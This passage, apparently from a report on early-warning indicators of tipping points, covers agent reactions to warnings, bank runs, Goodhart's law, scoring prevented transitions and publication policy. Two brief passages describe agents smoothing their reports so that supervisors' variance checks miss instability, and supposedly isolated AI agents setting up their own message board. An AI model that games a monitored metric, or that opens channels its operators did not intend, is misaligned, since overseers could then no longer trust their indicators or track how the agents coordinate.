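| a | r if nobody reacts | r if agents withdraw effort | r if agents add effort |
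|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | collapsed | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | collapsed | 0.20 |

When agents withdraw effort, the collapse comes while r is still 0.2. At a sampling interval of 1, the lag-1 autocorrelation is then only 0.82, so an analyst waiting for it to approach 1 would wait too long. Forecasts that extrapolate r also put the collapse too late. Suppose that a falls from 1 by 0.1 a year. A straight line through the values of r at the start and after four years reaches zero near the end of year nine, but the system collapses in year six.

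The agents' reaction can also turn a false alarm into a real collapse. At a = 0.7, the system is safe because the threshold is 0.4. If the shocks double in strength, k rises from 0.04 to 0.16, the threshold rises to 0.8, and the system collapses. Without the agents' reaction, the stronger shocks would have raised the variance but left the recovery rate at 0.7. Agents that watched autocorrelation instead of variance would not have reacted.

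Agents that respond to the warning by adding effort avert the transition at a = 0, so a scorer who checks only whether a collapse followed would count the alarm as false. At a = −0.2 the formula still gives a recovery rate of 0.12, but the system would collapse if the agents stopped adding effort. If they can add at most 0.3, they cannot prevent a collapse at a = −0.3.

A reaction can also weaken the warning signal or make it ambiguous. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* shows this by comparing a model of old-growth forest in Oregon with and without people who respond to the forest's condition.

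### Public signals and bank runs

Bank runs are the standard example of a self-fulfilling belief. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods, so it can't repay everyone at once. In Diamond and Dybvig's 1983 model, depositors should leave their money in if they expect others to do the same, and withdraw it if they expect a run. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning nobody gains by acting differently alone, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

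Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin helped develop models in which each person has slightly different private information. Because nobody can be sure what the others know, there may be only one equilibrium, with a definite probability of a run. A shared signal removes that uncertainty. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), all depositors see the same imperfect signal of a bank's health. A sufficiently bad signal makes a run the only equilibrium, a good one rules it out, and for signals in between, either outcome is possible. Since depositors act on the signal rather than the bank's true condition, a sound bank can suffer a run after a wrong signal.

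Morris and Shin also showed in 2002 why people may rely too heavily on public information. Suppose that everyone wants to judge a situation correctly but also to act like everyone else, and give the second aim a weight of w. If the public signal has precision p and each private signal precision q, the weight that people put on the public signal is

p / (p + (1 − w)·q)

When public and private signals are equally precise, agents give the public signal 50 per cent of the weight if w, how much they care about matching one another, is 0, and 83 per cent if w is 0.8. An error in the public signal therefore pushes everyone strongly in the same direction. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the argument for secrecy is weaker than it looks, because in the same model, making public information more precise does harm only if that information is less than an eighth as precise as private information.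 An early warning indicator with an AUC near 0.5 might well be that imprecise.

In past banking crises, people's reactions to a warning also depended on what they expected to happen next. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had sought emergency support from the Bank of England. Depositors queued at its branches the next day, and the run ended only after the government guaranteed their deposits. In May 2009 the US Federal Reserve published stress tests of 19 large banks and said that ten needed more capital. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found in 2010 that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that shares in banks with unexpectedly large gaps did worse. Published results can therefore move prices without causing a run. The US Treasury's promise of capital to banks that couldn't raise it privately probably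 helped prevent one.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, also gave risk indicators to language-model agents. Their simulated depositors saw a bank's default probability and their neighbours' posts, then decided whether to withdraw. Runs were more likely and faster when a bank's depositors had more connections to one another, even when the bank's finances were the same. The risk of failure spreading between banks rose sharply when the information spillover rate reached about 0.10. These findings concern the network and don't isolate the effect of showing the default probability, which would require a comparison with otherwise identical populations that can't see it.

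Two experiments described earlier show that a shared statistic can make a population of agents herd more, although neither statistic was a risk warning. In the music markets of Hashemi and colleagues, visible recommendation counts strongly shifted agents' choices. In Itkin's experiment, opinion totals kept GPT-4o's tendency to follow the majority from weakening in larger groups. Private warnings might not help much if the agents run on the same model, because they could all draw the same conclusion separately.

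### Indicators used as targets

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. An alarm threshold calibrated while nobody saw the indicator may therefore fail once the indicator is public. In the model above, publishing the indicator moves the collapse from a = 0 to a = 0.4, and an analyst with only the records from before publication couldn't know this.

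Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. If supervisors penalise agents for high variance, the agents can reduce the reported variance without making the system more stable. For example, if reports have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 and the agents start reporting the average of their last two values, the variance falls by a quarter while the autocorrelation rises to 0.75. A supervisor who tracked both would find it odd that they moved in opposite directions, but the agents could learn to adjust both. The same risk applies to the credit-to-GDP gap once it guides how much capital banks must hold.

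*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. Bank runs show the difference. Depositors who withdraw their money after a warning aren't trying to manipulate the indicator, and the warning can cause the bank to fail even if nobody has made the indicator a target.

### Do warnings lead to timely action?

A warning can also fail because people can't respond in time. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, tested this in a model of a lake fishery. The indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun, often too late to stop it. A late warning may still help if overfishing is the cause, because managers can cut fishing quickly. If the cause is shoreline development, they would have to start restoring habitat at least 45 years before the shift (Environmental Research Web, 2009). Biggs and colleagues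 recommend defining critical levels of the indicators instead of waiting for a change, and speeding up the policy response.

A well-chosen indicator can give some extra time to act. *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) compared six indicators in a model of a lake that receives too many nutrients. The initial analyses favoured one based on high-frequency fluctuations, even when managers knew little about the underlying processes.

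The absence of a warning can also change behaviour. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, modelled a decision-maker who receives a warning when an indicator passes a set level. The system helps the decision-maker learn where the tipping point is, but can encourage more risk-taking when it gives no warning. In the earlier example of 1,000 lakes, the absence of an alarm lowered the estimated risk of a transition from 5 to 2 per cent. A manager willing to accept a 5 per cent risk could then allow more pollution until the risk returned to that level. That may be a reasonable use of the information, but it leaves the lake no safer than it would be without the warning system.

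When several parties must act together, a warning also has to be precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 40 groups of six people play a game about avoiding catastrophe. Each player started with 40 dollars and could pay up to 4 dollars into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, and the others knew only that it was between 0 and 240. Halfway through, two sets of groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The table shows how many groups would have avoided catastrophe at a threshold of 120 dollars.

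| Information about the threshold | Groups that reached 120 dollars |
|---|---|
| Known from the start | 90% |
| Uncertain throughout | 30% |
| Warning: between 84 and 156 dollars | 40% |
| Warning: between 108 and 132 dollars | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with ten groups in each row, the difference between 70 and 30 per cent could be due to chance. Only 20 per cent of the groups with the narrow warning paid in the 132 dollars needed to be completely safe.

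*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a 750-person follow-up by the same researchers, tested warnings that the threshold was also nearer than expected. Groups now had to contribute about 150 tokens instead of 100. They contributed more after the warning, but only 28 per cent reached 150 when it was moderately precise and 36 per cent when it was very precise. Of the groups that faced a similarly high but uncertain threshold from the start, 28 per cent reached it. Even when groups knew the higher threshold exactly, only 64 per cent succeeded.

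Real indicators will rarely be as precise as the narrow warnings in these games. In Masuda's simulated system with a fold, the forecast threshold had a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so roughly a third of the forecasts would miss by more than 10 per cent even in good conditions. The players also knew that every warning was true, but nobody can know that about a real alarm.

### How to score a transition that didn't happen

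When people act on an alarm and prevent a transition, the alarm can look less accurate than it was. In the example of 1,000 lakes, the alarm sounded in 35 of the 50 lakes heading for a transition and in 190 of the other 950. Suppose that managers respond to every alarm and prevent the transition in 28 of the 35 lakes. Only seven lakes with an alarm then turn turbid, along with the 15 that the alarm missed.

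| Measure | Nobody acts | Managers act on every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms followed by a transition | 16% | 3% |
| Transitions preceded by an alarm | 70% | 32% |
| Cases without a transition that had an alarm | 20% | 22% |
| Informedness | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An alarm retrained on these results would estimate the risk after a rising indicator at only 3 per cent. If managers then stopped acting, the risk would return to 16 per cent, and the next retraining would raise the estimate again.

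The remedy is to estimate what would have happened without the warning. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes outcomes with a prediction in use from outcomes without it, which the 2020 theory of performative prediction doesn't do. The effect of using the warning is

P(transition | warning in use) − P(transition | warning not in use)

The second probability also shows whether the alarm was right about the danger. Lake managers could estimate it by not responding to a random fifth of the alarms, but about seven of those 45 lakes would turn turbid, which is a lot of damage to accept for an estimate. For AI agents, researchers can copy a population in a sandbox, show the warning to some copies and hide it from others. They should also keep copies in which operators see the warning but the agents don't, to separate the effect of warning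 the agents from the effect of warning the operators.

### Secret, delayed or public?

Keeping the indicator secret stops agents from running or manipulating it, and the alarm's measured error rates stay valid for longer. Secrecy suits a system that an operator can stabilise alone. But agents that could help don't know that help is needed, outsiders can't check the alarm's record, and anyone with inside access can exploit it. Secrets can also leak, and Northern Rock's depositors reacted badly when they learned of support for the bank from a news report. An operator decides what goes into AI agents' prompts, but the supposedly isolated agents of July 2026 set up a message board, so an operator shouldn't assume that agents will never find the indicator.

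Delayed publication lets outsiders check an alarm after the period it covers, as the sealed crash forecasts did. It suits cases where accountability matters more than the agents' help. But if agents respond to old values, the delay can destabilise their response. Suppose agents in the model above set their added effort by the previous period's variance, so that the next r is a + k/r. At a = −0.1 and starting from r = 0.2, the recovery rate goes to 0.1, 0.3, 0.03, 1.1 and then below zero. The agents alternate between doing too much and too little until the system collapses, although the same response without the delay would have kept it stable at r = 0.16.

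An immediate public warning is best when many agents must act together and would naturally help, but it is dangerous when each agent can protect itself by leaving first. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between needing an accurate prediction and wanting to change the outcome, and an operator who publishes a warning needs to decide which matters more. If the goal is to prevent collapse, a public warning that turns out wrong because everyone helped is better than an accurate one kept secret.

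An operator can also make publication safer by limiting the harmful response. Deposit insurance does this for banks by removing most depositors' reason to run. In the model, if agents can withdraw at most 0.15 of stabilising effort, the collapse comes at a = 0.15 instead of 0.4. An operator could require trading agents to keep quoting prices for a minimum time, or prevent purchasing assistants from all dropping a supplier in the same hour. The operator needs to set the limit before publishing the indicator, because announcing it during an alarm would give the agents another reason to leave.
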